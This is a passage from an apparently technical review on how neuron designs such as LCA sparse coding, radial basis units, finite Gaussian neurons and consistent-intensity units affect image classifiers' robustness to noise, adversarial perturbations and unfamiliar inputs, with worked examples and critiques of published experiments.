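The input (1, 0) drives the first neuron with 1 and the second with 0.6. Both states start at zero and rise, and the second neuron briefly crosses the threshold. But as the first neuron's response approaches 0.9, it subtracts 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 from the second neuron's drive. That leaves a drive of 0.06, which is below the threshold, so the second neuron stops responding.

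If the input changes to (1, 0.5), the first neuron's weighted sum is still 1, because the change is at right angles to the first pattern. The second neuron's weighted sum rises to 0.6 + 0.4 = 1, so both neurons settle at the same response a, which satisfies a = 1 − 0.6a − 0.1. This gives a = 0.9 ÷ 1.6, or about 0.56. The first neuron's response has dropped by more than a third, although its own weighted sum hasn't changed.

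| Input | First neuron's weighted sum | Second neuron's weighted sum | First neuron's response | Second neuron's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −0.5) | 1 | 0.2 | 0.90 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0 |
| (1, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| (1, 1.25) | 1 | 1.6 | 0 | 1.50 |

Without inhibition, both neurons would respond to (1, 0.5) with 0.9. The reconstruction would overshoot to (1.44, 0.72), and the energy would be 0.30. With inhibition, the reconstruction is (0.9, 0.45) and the energy is 0.12. The first neuron is silent by the time the input reaches (1, 1.25), which points almost exactly along the second pattern. It is also silent for (1, 5), a bad match to which a plain weighted-sum unit gives its full response.

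The first row shows that an LCA neuron is hyperselective only in directions where a competitor's pattern fits the input better. Moving the input down to (1, −0.5) takes it as far from the first pattern as moving it up to (1, 0.5), but the first neuron still gives 0.9 because no neuron has a pattern on that side.

### From curved surfaces to resistance to attack

The argument that Paiton and colleagues make from this competition to robustness has several steps, and they are not equally secure.

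Simple algebra proves that weighted-sum units have flat iso-response surfaces, while neurons that interact within a layer will in general have curved ones. The algebra doesn't show whether these surfaces bend away from the origin, as hyperselectivity requires, or towards it.

Paiton and colleagues measured the direction of the curvature in LCA networks trained on 256-pixel patches of natural images. They sampled 100 neurons from each network and cut through the space of possible images along 600 planes for each neuron. Every plane contained the neuron's own pattern. Half also contained the pattern of another neuron in the layer, and the other half ran in random directions. With 900 test images per plane, this came to 54 million presentations for each network size. The surfaces bent away from the origin in nearly all the planes relevant to the data, and they bent more in networks with more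 neurons. But the researchers measured only one side of each plane and mirrored it to get the other. In the planes defined by a second neuron, they measured the side where that competitor lies. For the two-neuron example, this method would show a surface that curves on both sides, although it is flat on one.

For small changes, it follows from geometry that if the surface bends away from the origin, the steepest path to a higher response leads towards the neuron's pattern. In the two-neuron example, while both neurons are active, the first neuron's response to an input (x, y) is x − 0.75y − 0.0625. From (1, 0.5), the steepest path goes 0.75 down for every 1 to the right, so it leads towards the axis on which the first pattern lies.

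The rest of the argument is conjecture. Paiton and colleagues expect that almost any change that raises a neuron's response will point towards its pattern, and therefore that attacks on a whole classifier will have to add recognisable features. There are exceptions. Moving the input from (1, 0.5) to (1.08, 0.6) raises the first neuron's response slightly, from 0.5625 to 0.5675, but turns the input away from that neuron's pattern. A classifier also draws on many neurons, so an attacker may not need to raise any one neuron's response very far. Paiton and colleagues predict the same behaviour for attacks that don't use gradients, but did not test this.

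The last conjecture is that competition forces an attacker to make a larger change to the input. Paiton and colleagues acknowledge that their geometry doesn't directly address the size of the change, and the two-neuron example shows why it can't. If an attacker may change each coordinate by at most ε, the first neuron's response to (1, 0.5) can rise by 1.75ε, because lowering y weakens the competitor. The same attack raises a weighted-sum unit's response by only ε. Competition lowers the response to a poor match, so the response has further to rise to reach a given high level, but it also makes the response steeper. Whether the attacker needs a larger change therefore depends on how high the response must get.

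Luther and Seung (2022), in *Sensitivity of sparse codes to image distortions*, studied this steepness for the layer as a whole. They divided the change in the neurons' responses by the change in the image that caused it. If two active neurons have patterns with overlap g, and the image changes along the difference between those patterns, the ratio is

1 ÷ √(1 − g).

For an overlap of 0.6 this is about 1.58, and it grows without limit as the patterns become identical. In a sparse code trained on MNIST, the difference between two heavily overlapping patterns often looked like a slightly shifted stroke, so the code was more sensitive to gentle warping of a digit than to blending in a different image, which usually shows another digit. A network trained with labels was more sensitive to blending than to warping, as a classifier needs to be. Sparse codes were least sensitive to random noise,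 so they may resist noise but still be fragile in other ways.

LCA neurons become selective because their patterns overlap, but that overlap also weakens the mathematical guarantee that they are stable. *Architectural Adversarial Robustness* (2020) explains that sparse codes can be provably insensitive to noise in the input, but that the guarantee depends on the largest overlap between any two patterns and is stronger when patterns are close to right angles. Without overlap, though, the neurons don't inhibit each other and their surfaces are flat.

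### How selective are LCA neurons?

Paiton and colleagues first compared three networks on a standard test from physiology, using striped patterns at 16 orientations. One network was linear, one had a pointwise nonlinearity and a training penalty for frequent activity, and one was an LCA. Each had 768 neurons and was trained on a million patches of natural images. They measured selectivity by circular variance, which is 0 for a neuron that responds to a single orientation and 1 for one that responds equally to all. All three networks learned filters resembling oriented edges, but the LCA neurons were the most selective, whether their patterns were coarse or fine.

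Stripes are an easy test because a long, thin linear filter can also respond to only a narrow range of orientations. The second experiment counted how many of 100,000 natural image patches drove each neuron to at least half of its maximum response. It compared the LCA with a linear network that had the same weights, so differences in the learned patterns could not explain the result. Fewer patches drove the LCA neurons to that level, and those that did were closer in angle to the neuron's own pattern.

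This is good evidence that the LCA makes neurons more selective with their weights held fixed, but weaker evidence that competition is responsible, because the linear network also lacked the threshold. Even without competition, a threshold that subtracts a constant from every weighted sum would reduce the number of patches above the halfway mark. A third network with the same weights and threshold but no inhibition would have separated the effect of competition from that of the threshold.

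### The attacks on digits and small photographs

To test robustness, Paiton and colleagues compared a classifier with an LCA first layer to an ordinary fully connected network. They used MNIST and a cropped, grayscale version of CIFAR-10, and varied the number of layers (two or three) and the width of the first layer (two sizes).

Their attack picked a wrong label at random and changed the pixels in small steps until the classifier assigned that label 90% confidence. The attack was unbounded, meaning that only the valid range of pixel values limited the changes. They measured robustness as the mean squared difference between the original image and the image at which the attack stopped.

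The LCA network required a larger change on average in all but one case, which Paiton and colleagues do not explain. The advantage was smaller on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, and smaller when the classifier behind the LCA layer had two layers instead of one. Paiton and colleagues agree that putting a standard classifier on top of a sparse code adds vulnerability. On MNIST, the altered images also tended to look like the target digit. In one example, a 1 that the network labelled as a 3 after the change resembled a 3. On CIFAR-10, the changes had no recognisable relation to the target class, so only the results on handwritten digits support the more interesting half of the prediction.

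The controls were better than is usual in this literature. The researchers matched the networks' confidence, which was especially important for this attack, since a network could otherwise look robust only because its confidence rose slowly. They also inspected the gradients by hand for signs of gradient masking. On one pair of MNIST networks, they repeated the test with a second attack that searches for smaller changes, and the result was similar.

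The paired networks still differed in some ways. Clean accuracy was similar on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the LCA networks were 1 to 5 percentage points worse (56% against 61% in the largest gap). More importantly, the LCA layer had learned its patterns without labels, while the comparison network had learned its first layer from labels, in most cases with units randomly silenced during training. The gain could therefore come from the kind of features the layer learned rather than from competition between neurons. The selectivity experiment avoided this problem by copying the weights, but the attack experiment did not.

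Widening the first layer also did not increase robustness, although wider layers have more strongly curved surfaces. Paiton and colleagues suspect that they did not widen it enough, since curvature differed little between the networks with two and four times as many neurons as pixels. Until someone tests a much wider layer, the result counts somewhat against curvature as the cause of robustness.

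The experiment also does not measure accuracy under a limit on the size of the input change. Making a network 90% confident in a chosen label takes a larger change than causing any mistake. A network could therefore need a larger change than other networks to reach that confidence, yet be no harder to push into a mistake.

### A layer with fixed covariability

Neurons can also constrain one another when only some combinations of their activity are allowed. In the brain, the activity of different neurons is correlated, and these correlations tend to stay the same for long periods, even when this hampers learning. In *Fixed Inter-Neuron Covariability Induces Adversarial Robustness*, Shah and Raj (2023) reasoned that an attack would do less damage if a layer allowed only combinations of activity that fit a learned pattern.

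Their first evidence came from comparing two networks, one trained on ordinary images of clothing from the Fashion-MNIST dataset and the other on attacked versions of those images. When they attacked both networks, the correlations between units changed much less in the second, which was more robust. Stable correlations might protect a network, or they might only accompany robustness.

To test the first possibility, they built a layer that starts from ordinary feedforward responses a and adjusts them in 16 steps to reduce

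(squared length of a − ReLU(W·a + c)) + λ × (squared length of x − V·a − d),

where x is the layer's input and W, V, c and d are learned values that stay fixed after training. The first term compares each unit's response with a prediction made from the other units. No unit may help to predict itself, since otherwise every pattern of activity would count as consistent. The second term requires the responses to retain enough information to reconstruct the input, which stops the layer from settling on a trivial answer such as complete silence. The layer thus favours consistent patterns but doesn't strictly exclude others.

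This second term closely resembles the reconstruction term in sparse coding, but the interaction between units is more general. The learned weights in W can be positive or negative, so neighbours can raise a unit's activity to match their own as well as lower it. Shah and Raj did not measure iso-response surfaces, so their results concern interaction between neurons in general and are only indirectly relevant to hyperselectivity.

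Shah and Raj compared the layer with ordinary networks of similar size, using a strong automated version of projected gradient descent. On Fashion-MNIST, with changes of up to 0.05 per pixel, the layer's accuracy was 46.9%, against 39.2% for the ordinary network. At 0.1 it was 12.7% against 7.7%, and at 0.2 both were close to zero. The layer was also more accurate on recordings of spoken digits, with 32.2% against 20.7% at one of the smaller attack sizes. On MNIST it was slightly worse under the weakest attack and slightly better under the others. They report an average gain of 6 percentage points on MNIST, but the gain calculated from their accuracy figures is about 1.5.

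Training on attacked examples made far more difference. On Fashion-MNIST, it raised the ordinary network's accuracy from zero to 53.5% at an attack size of 0.2. Adding the new layer to this training raised accuracy on spoken digits at every attack size. On Fashion-MNIST, adding the layer lowered accuracy at 0.2 and 0.3 but raised it under larger attacks, and on MNIST it lowered accuracy at 0.3 and above.

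Accuracy under attack depended heavily on the number of adjustment steps. With one, two or four steps, accuracy on attacked Fashion-MNIST images stayed near 36%, below the ordinary network's 39.2%. It rose to 40.3% with eight steps and 49.3% with sixteen, while clean accuracy hardly changed. Shah and Raj conclude that more consistent activity makes the network more robust. That may be right, but each extra step also lengthens the computation an attacker has to trace gradients through, which can cause gradient masking. Transferring attacks from the four-step network to the sixteen-step one would be an easy first check for this.

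### Sparse coding in larger networks

All of these networks were small. Later researchers have put sparse coding into ResNets, and the results divide sharply between noise and adversarial attacks.

In *Revisiting Sparse Convolutional Model for Visual Recognition* (2022), Dai, Li and colleagues replaced the first layer of a ResNet-18 with one that minimises the sparse coding energy over a whole image. The new layer uses only two steps of a fast search method instead of the LCA's gradual dynamics. Clean accuracy on ImageNet barely changed, at 69.5% against 69.0%, and accuracy on noisy images rose by about 2 percentage points.

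Dai and colleagues then raised λ when testing on noisy images. This step is based on a proof that if a clean input consists of few enough patterns and λ is proportional to the size of the noise, then under certain technical conditions the noise will not activate any neuron that should be silent. In the experiments, the best λ rose with the severity of the noise, and choosing it well added another 3 to 4 points on ImageNet. To choose it, they had to know the type of noise in advance.

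In *Training-Adaptive Convolutional Sparse Coding via Information Bottleneck for Robust Visual Representation*, Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead let each layer learn its own λ, and replaced every convolutional layer, not just the first. Their network can also readjust λ after training, using 100 unlabeled corrupted images.

| ResNet-18 variant (accuracy on ImageNet, %) | Clean | Gaussian noise | Shot noise | Impulse noise |
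|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 69.0 | 22.7 | 21.8 | 17.4 |
| Sparse first layer (Dai and colleagues) | 69.5 | 25.0 | 24.0 | 19.1 |
| Same, with λ raised for the noise | – | 29.2 | 27.6 | 22.0 |
| Same, with λ unchanged but new normalisation statistics | – | 29.1 | 27.6 | 22.0 |
| All layers sparse, learned λ (Qin and colleagues) | 72.5 | 27.2 | 26.3 | 22.1 |
| Same, with λ readjusted | – | 31.0 | 29.6 | 23.5 |

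The fourth row, from Qin and colleagues, is the most informative. They used noisy images to recompute the normalisation statistics, the stored averages that a ResNet uses to rescale activity between layers. This gave almost the same accuracy as raising λ, without changing the sparse layer's threshold. Much of the apparent benefit of stronger selectivity is therefore available by other means. Nobody has reported the obvious companion test in this series, an ordinary ResNet-18 with recomputed statistics.

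Better overall accuracy explains part of the rest. The network with sparse coding in every layer gained 4.5 points on Gaussian noise before any readjustment, but it also gained 3.6 points on clean images. The sparse first layer of Dai and colleagues is cleaner evidence in this respect because it gained more on noise than on clean images. Both teams tested only pixel-by-pixel noise, not blur or weather, and Qin and colleagues ran no adversarial attacks.

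Dai and colleagues did run adversarial attacks on CIFAR-10. Under projected gradient descent with changes of up to 8/255 per pixel value, accuracy was 0.11% with the sparse layer and 0.01% without it. They report that tuning λ raised the sparse layer's accuracy to 35%, but they had designed the attacked images to fool the network with its original λ. The 0.11% is therefore the fairer estimate of the layer's accuracy against an informed attacker.

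*LCANets* (2022) reached the same conclusion with an actual LCA layer at the front of convolutional networks for images and video. These networks were clearly more accurate than standard ones on corrupted images. In slides presenting the work, Teti notes that most earlier attacks on sparse coding front ends had used little or no knowledge of the sparse layer. Attacks with full knowledge of it succeeded, and *LCANets* concludes that, contrary to earlier hypotheses, sparse coding layers are not very robust. This is compatible with what Paiton and colleagues measured, since a network can require larger changes on average before an attack reaches 90% confidence and still give wrong answers when changes are kept within a fixed limit. The LCA layer did help when the rest of the network had trained on attacked images, so it may be more useful alongside that training than in place of it.

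The amount of computation required has also slowed larger tests. *WARP-LCA* (2024) identifies the computation needed to find the responses as a major obstacle to using sparse coding, and tries to shorten the search by starting each neuron from a predicted state instead of from zero. The all-sparse network of Qin and colleagues processed 153 ImageNet images per second in training, compared with 1,689 for a version with sparse coding in the first layer only and 2,100 for the ordinary ResNet-18. In *LCANets++*, Dibbo, Moore and colleagues (2023) placed LCA competition in several layers of a network for classifying sounds. Their gradient attack was the one-step fast gradient sign method, which is too weak to show whether deeper competition would survive the attacks that defeated a single layer.

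## Can a unit respond only near the inputs it has learned?

An LCA neuron's response weakens only in directions where another neuron's pattern fits the input better. A unit that measures distance can limit its response without competing neurons. It stores one particular input, called its centre, and its response falls towards zero as the input moves away from that centre in any direction.

### Distance from a centre

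The best-known distance unit is the Gaussian radial basis function (RBF):

response = exp(−d² ÷ σ²),

where d is the straight-line distance from the input to the centre and σ is the unit's width. Suppose that the width is 1 and the centre is (1, 0). A weighted-sum unit with weights (1, 0) gives the same response at that point, but the two units behave very differently as the input moves away.

| Distance from the centre | Gaussian unit, any direction | Weighted sum, moving along the weights | Weighted sum, moving at right angles |
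|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 width | 0.37 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 widths | 0.018 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 widths | 0.0001 | 4 | 1 |

The Gaussian unit's iso-response surfaces are spheres around its centre, so only a limited region of inputs can excite it, whereas a weighted-sum unit responds to half of the input space. *Revisiting Non-separable Binary Classification and its Applications in Anomaly Detection* (2023) measures this difference with a "closing number", the smallest number of units of one type whose regions can overlap in a closed region. The closing number is 1 for a Gaussian unit and n + 1 for units with flat boundaries and n inputs. In two dimensions, for example, it takes three straight lines to enclose a triangle. Enclosing a region of 784-pixel images would therefore take at least 785 such units, and even then there is no reason to expect training to arrange them so that the region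 closes.

A drawback of closure is that the unit treats a stronger version of its own pattern as a mismatch. The input (3, 0) points in the same direction as the centre (1, 0) but is two widths away, so the response is only 0.018.

### Why ReLU networks become confident far from their data

In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (2018), Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved that whole networks can have the same open-ended response as ordinary units. A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many flat-sided regions, and within each region every class score is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

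Multiplying an image by a growing factor α moves the input outwards along a straight line. A straight line that leaves one of these regions can't re-enter it, and there are only finitely many regions, so the input eventually reaches one that it never leaves. From then on, each class score changes at a steady rate, and the gap between the fastest-rising score and the others grows without limit. With two classes, the network's confidence is about 73% when the gap is 1, 99.3% when it is 5 and 99.995% when it is 10.

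The theorem holds for almost every starting image, as long as no two classes have identical weights in the final region. Rejecting low-confidence inputs can't solve the problem, because the network classifies the problematic inputs with very high confidence.

Hein and colleagues tested the prediction by scaling up the pixel values of random noise images until a network was 99.9% confident in some class. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. Real pixel values have a maximum, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to valid images. But when they clipped the scaled noise to the valid range, ordinary networks trained on four datasets were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

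An RBF network with one layer of Gaussian units can't behave this way. Far from every centre, the units output almost zero, so the class scores are nearly equal. Hein and colleagues also proved what distance is enough to make the class probabilities nearly equal. For example, if there are ten classes and the output weights of any two classes differ by at most 100 in total, an input more than 2.7 widths from every centre gets a probability between 9% and 11% for each class. They describe proving something similar for a class of neural networks as a very important open problem.

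### The first experiments and the training problem

Goodfellow and colleagues saw this drop in confidence in their RBF network for MNIST. It averaged 1.2% confidence in its mistakes on attacked digits, compared with 60.6% on clean digits. They did not report its clean error rate, so it is unclear how many of the mistakes the attack caused. The network still shared some behavior with linear classifiers. When it and a standard deep network both misclassified an attacked digit, they chose the same wrong class 54.3% of the time.

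They then tried to build deeper networks with quadratic units, including deep RBF networks. Every model with enough inhibition to resist the attack fitted even its training data badly.

This is probably because training moves a centre in proportion to the slope of the unit's response, and this slope vanishes far from the centre. A Gaussian with a width of 1 has a slope of 0.74 at a distance of one width, and a slope a thousand times smaller at three widths. With many inputs, a random centre is almost certain to start too far away. If each of 784 pixels differs from the centre by just half a width, the total distance is 14 widths, and training moves the centre by practically nothing.

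One way around this is to use distance units only in the last layer. LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, did so, but its training relied on several tricks tuned to MNIST, and later networks replaced the distance units with weighted sums. In *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited* (2018), Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra revived the idea with a simpler training method. Ordinary convolutional layers turn the image into ten features, and each class has a unit that measures the distance d from its own learned location in the space of features. Training minimises

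(d for the correct class) + (sum over the wrong classes of max(0, λ − d)),

which pulls the features towards the correct class and pushes them at least λ away from the others. Because the loss uses the distance itself and not its exponential, the signal doesn't vanish when the distance is large. The network rejects an image if even the nearest class is further away than a chosen threshold.

Without rejection, the best version of this network reached 99.2% accuracy on MNIST, against 99.1% for a similar network with a standard output layer. Habib Zadeh and colleagues then tried to turn each of 100 digits into all nine wrong digits. With the threshold set so that clean accuracy was 98%, an iterated attack succeeded for 3.9 of the nine targets on average, compared with 1.0 for the standard network, although it had to change the images more than it did for the standard network. Adding random noise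 to the training images cut the figure to 0.8, against 1.2 for a standard network trained with the same noise. A stricter threshold cut it to 0.03 but lowered clean accuracy to 95%. Most of the protection therefore came from training with noise and rejecting more images, not from the distance units alone.

This design also closes the regions only in feature space. The layers before the distance units are ordinary ReLU layers, which may map a very unfamiliar image close to a class's location. Habib Zadeh and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest training on examples that the network should reject.

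### Measuring only the worst mismatch

Luca de Alfaro took distance units into every layer. In *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks*, de Alfaro (2018) introduced the RBFI unit, where the I stands for the infinity norm, a distance that counts only the largest difference. Its response is

exp(−max over i of (uᵢ(xᵢ − wᵢ))²),

where xᵢ is an input, wᵢ is the matching coordinate of the centre and uᵢ sets how much that input matters. The unit works like a logical AND, because one bad mismatch in an input that matters is enough to silence it. Some layers use 1 minus this response instead.

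Suppose every u is 3 and each of 784 pixels moves 0.1 away from the centre. The unit's response depends only on the largest scaled mismatch, which is 0.3, so the response is exp(−0.09), or 0.91. A Gaussian unit with the same scaling would add up all 784 squared mismatches, and its response would fall to almost zero. Using only the largest mismatch prevents small changes to many pixels from accumulating, as they do in a weighted sum, where this accumulation makes the worst-case attack so effective.

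The RBFI unit is less tolerant of a large change to one pixel. If a single pixel changes by 1, the response drops to 0.0001. All of de Alfaro's attacks limited how much each pixel could change, which is the measure of change the unit was designed for, so they did not test this weakness.

To train the network, de Alfaro replaced the true slopes with "pseudogradients". When the squared mismatch z is 9, the true slope of exp(−z) is about 0.0001 in magnitude, while the replacement, 1 ÷ √(1 + z), is 0.32. The true gradient of the maximum reaches only the input with the largest mismatch, so the pseudogradient passes some of the signal to inputs whose mismatch is nearly as large. In networks with three layers of 512 units and an output layer, pseudogradients raised accuracy on MNIST from 86.4% to 96.8%.

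In *A New Family of Neural Networks Provably Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Agrawal, de Alfaro and Helmbold renamed the same units max-of-weighted-distance (MWD) units and tested them with some attacks that followed the true gradients and others that followed the pseudogradients. The attacks could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Network (accuracy on MNIST, %) | Clean | One-step attack | Ten-step attack | Projected gradient descent |
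|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 98.6 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 81.2 |
| MWD, attacked with true gradients | 97.0 | 94.9 | 93.3 | 92.3 |
| MWD, attacked with pseudogradients | 97.0 | 85.9 | 78.9 | 90.7 |

The MWD network's accuracy fell by 14 percentage points when the ten-step attack had more useful gradients, so part of its apparent robustness was gradient masking. The last column is weak evidence for either type of network, because its version of projected gradient descent left the ReLU network 81.2% accurate, while the simpler ten-step attack reduced that network's accuracy to almost nothing.

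The proof in the same paper is stronger evidence, because it doesn't depend on finding a good attack. Agrawal and colleagues calculated the range of values that each unit could take if every pixel changed by up to a given amount. For example, if a unit has one input with u = 3 and a centre of 1, and the input is between 0.8 and 1, the response must be between 0.70 and 1. They then used these ranges to calculate the ranges for the next layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct class is still above the highest possible score for every other class, no attack of that size can change the answer.

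This method proved that the MWD network correctly classifies more than 83% of the MNIST test images even when each pixel is changed by up to 0.2. The proof guarantees correct answers and not just low confidence, and gradient masking can't produce such a guarantee. Simple attacks of the same size reduced the ReLU network's accuracy to below 5%.

The proven accuracy also exceeded the measured accuracy of ReLU networks trained on attacked images, for changes between 0.05 and 0.25. That comparison probably overstates the advantage of the MWD units. One of the ReLU networks was trained on images from the projected gradient descent attack, which had barely worked on an ordinary network, and each ReLU network was trained only once, for ten passes through the data.

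MNIST also suits these units unusually well, since nearly all of its pixels are close to black or white. De Alfaro therefore capped u at 3, which is high enough to tell black from white but low enough to tolerate moderate changes. With a cap of 10 the network was less robust, although penalising sensitivity during training restored most of the lost robustness. Photographs carry more information in intermediate values, so it may be harder to find a setting that filters out disturbances without also losing information in the picture. Both papers tested only fully connected networks on MNIST and left convolutional networks for later work.

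### Adding a range limit to an ordinary neuron

Grezes (2023), in *Finite Gaussian Neurons*, kept the weighted sum and multiplied its output by a Gaussian:

response = φ(w·x) × exp(−d² ÷ σ²),

where φ is the usual nonlinearity. If σ is very large, the Gaussian is close to 1 for all of the training data and the neuron behaves like an ordinary one. This makes it possible to convert an existing network without retraining it. It also helps with vanishing gradients, because each neuron starts with a range wide enough to cover the data. Further training then adds a penalty of λσ² to the loss, which shrinks the range as far as the data allow.

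When an input is out of range, the first layer outputs zeros, but the second layer's bias terms would still produce a response. To prevent this, Grezes multiplied each neuron's Gaussian by the largest Gaussian value in the previous layer, so that when an input is out of range for the whole first layer, the later layers output zeros too.

On MNIST, the original network and its converted versions all had more than 97% accuracy on images held back from training. The original was more than 50% confident about most images of random noise. After one extra pass through the training data, the converted network gave almost all of these images an output of zero for every class. It was much worse at rejecting handwritten letters, most of which it treated as the original network did, often with high confidence.

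Grezes also ran the one-step fast gradient sign attack, counting it as successful only if it changed a correct answer to a wrong one with more than 50% confidence. By this measure, a network that had trained for 100 further passes, with strong pressure to shrink σ, resisted the attack completely. But the network gave zero for every class on all attacked images, even when each pixel had changed by just one step on the 0 to 255 scale. It made no confident mistakes, but it also failed to recognise digits that a person could not tell from the originals. A Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value, correctly recognised slightly altered digits, but this was an easier test because the digits had been designed to fool the original network.

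It is odd that a network could reject such tiny changes but accept new digits written by other people. Changing all 784 pixels by one step moves an image a distance of only 0.11, and two different digits are much further apart than that. This may be because the margins of MNIST images are almost always blank. In one of the variants Grezes describes, a neuron has a separate width for each pixel, so it could learn to stop responding whenever a margin pixel is not exactly black. It would then reject noise and attacked images but accept new digits and letters. Attacking only the pixels that vary between training images would test this.

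For the harder speech experiments, Grezes used SPEECHCOMMANDS, a collection of more than 100,000 one-second recordings of 30 words, and a convolutional network that works directly on the sound wave. The ordinary network and four Finite Gaussian versions each classified between 84% and 86% of the test recordings correctly. The two Finite Gaussian versions with the most training made essentially no confident predictions about white noise.

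Three of the four Finite Gaussian networks did better than the ordinary network against the Carlini-Wagner attack, which searches for a small change to the input that produces a chosen wrong answer. The exception was a converted network that had trained for 21 further passes. This is puzzling because more training should have tightened its range. Projected gradient descent fooled the Finite Gaussian networks as reliably as the ordinary one, and two of them gave their wrong answers with extremely high confidence. A limited range protects a network only if the attack has to leave that range, and these attacks evidently did not. Grezes concluded that changing the neuron would probably not be enough to stop such attacks.

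### Teaching ordinary units to reject

Training data can also produce closed regions. In *Utilizing a null class to restrict decision spaces* (2020), Roos gave an ordinary convolutional network for MNIST an eleventh output, for images that are not digits. On average, half of the training examples were "null" images of up to three kinds: random noise, averages of two different digits, and digits cut into tiles and shuffled.

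Accuracy on clean digits stayed at about 99%. Roos then tested the null-trained networks on digits that a one-step attack had altered just enough to fool a network trained without null images. Training with random noise alone helped only slightly. Adding averaged and shuffled digits to the training reduced the rate at which the networks chose a wrong digit almost to zero.

The choice of null images mattered because different kinds protected different parts of the input space. Since MNIST pixels are mostly black or white, digits sit near the corners of the space of possible images, and an attack moves them away from one corner towards another. Averages of two digits lie between these corners and protected the network against changes of up to about 0.6 per pixel. Shuffled digits protected it against changes of about 0.5 or more.

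Most of this protection again came from rejecting images. The best networks assigned nearly every image with a change above 0.1 to the null class, including many that people could easily read. Roos also designed all the attacks against the network without null training. An attacker with access to a null-trained network could search for changes that avoid the null class, but Roos did not test this.

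Other experiments suggest that such a search would often succeed unless the network was trained to resist it. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a standard network to make no errors on random noise, but noise images altered by one gradient step still fooled it. Hein and colleagues searched around each noise image for the version that made the network most confident, then trained the network to assign every class equal probability on that version. On CIFAR-10, this reduced average confidence on noise altered in this way from 100% to 11%. Test error did not rise, going from 8.9% to 8.4%.

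So ordinary units can learn to give low confidence to noise, even under attack, without any change to their integration function. But they lack the guarantee that an RBF network has. After the new training, the CIFAR-10 network still became 99.9% confident when noise images were scaled up by a median factor of 45, compared with 8 before. For real unfamiliar images, AUROC rose from 85.0% to 98.1% on house numbers from SVHN but stayed at about 85% on CIFAR-100, whose photographs look much more like those in CIFAR-10.

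## Can a unit respond to the match of a pattern instead of a weighted sum?

A distance unit treats a brighter copy of its pattern as a mismatch. This is a handicap in photographs, where the same edge can be bright in one picture and faint in another. A unit could avoid the problem by responding to how closely the proportions of its inputs match those of the pattern, whatever their overall strength.

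### Dividing by the weights

Spratling and Schütt designed the Consistent Intensity Metric (CIM) so that a unit can respond to how well its inputs match a pattern. A weighted-sum unit multiplies each input by its weight, whereas a CIM unit divides each input by its weight and responds more weakly the more the resulting ratios vary. The following table shows what happens with weights of (1, 2, 3).

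| Input | Weighted sum | Ratios of inputs to weights | Variance of the ratios |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4, 6) | 28 | 2, 2, 2 | 0 |
| (14, 4, 2) | 28 | 14, 2, 0.67 | 36 |
| (4, 8, 12) | 56 | 4, 4, 4 | 0 |
| (2.2, 4, 5.7) | 27.3 | 2.2, 2, 1.9 | 0.02 |

The weighted sum is the same for the first two inputs, although the second has the pattern almost backwards. It also doubles when the pattern becomes twice as bright. The variance distinguishes the match from the mismatch, stays the same when the brightness changes, and barely changes with the slight distortion in the last row.

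Inputs whose ratios to the weights are all equal lie on the line through the origin and the weight vector. If the response depended only on the variance of these ratios, the iso-response surfaces would be tubes around this line. Moving along a tube makes the pattern brighter or fainter without changing the response. Starting from a perfect match, any change at right angles to the weights leaves the line and weakens the response. The unit would therefore be hyperselective in every direction that a weighted-sum unit ignores. A Gaussian distance unit's response also falls off along the line, where it should not.

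A working unit's response must also depend on the input's intensity, because variance alone would favor blank and dim inputs. A blank input has ratios of 0, 0 and 0, so it would count as a perfect match. Variance also grows with the square of the input's strength, so a dim mismatch would look much better than a bright one. At a tenth of its strength, for example, the mismatched input (14, 4, 2) has a variance of only 0.36. Spratling and Schütt describe their metric in words and a diagram but give no formula, so it is unclear how the metric accounts for intensity.

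Division also changes what a small weight means. In a weighted sum, an input with a weight near zero has little effect. In a CIM unit, a small weight means that the unit's pattern has a small value at that input, and dividing by the weight makes the unit very sensitive to changes there. Changing an input by 0.1 changes the ratio by 1 if the weight is 0.1, but by only 0.05 if the weight is 2. Because a small weight can't mark an input as unimportant, each CIM unit learns a second number for every input, called a mask, which sets how much that input contributes to the variance. With weights of (1, 2, 3), the input (2, 4, 30) gives ratios of 2, 2 and 10, but it is still a perfect match if the third mask is zero.

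### Results on six image collections

Spratling and Schütt replaced the convolutional layers and ReLUs of small image classifiers with CIM units. A CIM unit stores two numbers per connection, so they changed the number of units in each layer to keep the total parameter count about equal. The networks had between 44,000 and 2.15 million parameters. The table lists the conventional network first in each pair.

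| Training data | Clean accuracy (%) | Corrupted accuracy (%) | AUROC for unfamiliar images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.8 → 99.1 | 71.5 → 84.7 | 95.4 → 98.0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.6 → 91.2 | 44.7 → 54.0 | 78.6 → 97.9 |
| SVHN | 89.8 → 93.9 | 51.4 → 46.0 | 85.7 → 98.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.4 → 86.6 | 71.0 → 71.7 | 72.3 → 82.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.9 → 62.7 | 39.5 → 40.7 | 63.8 → 73.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 39.3 → 44.1 | 10.9 → 12.8 | 51.2 → 53.4 |

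On average, the CIM networks gained 2.14 percentage points in clean accuracy, 3.46 in corrupted accuracy and 9.34 in AUROC. The gain in clean accuracy is interesting because one might expect more selective units to miss unusual examples of familiar classes.

The average gain on corrupted images comes almost entirely from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contain small grayscale pictures on plain backgrounds. On the four collections of colour images, the CIM networks were on average 0.4 points less accurate, mainly because their accuracy fell on SVHN. Some of the gains also seem to reflect better classification overall rather than greater resistance to corruption. Corruption lowered the accuracy of the conventional CIFAR-10 network by 12.4 points and that of the CIM network by 14.8. The loss was also larger for the CIM networks on SVHN and Tiny ImageNet, and smaller on the other three collections.

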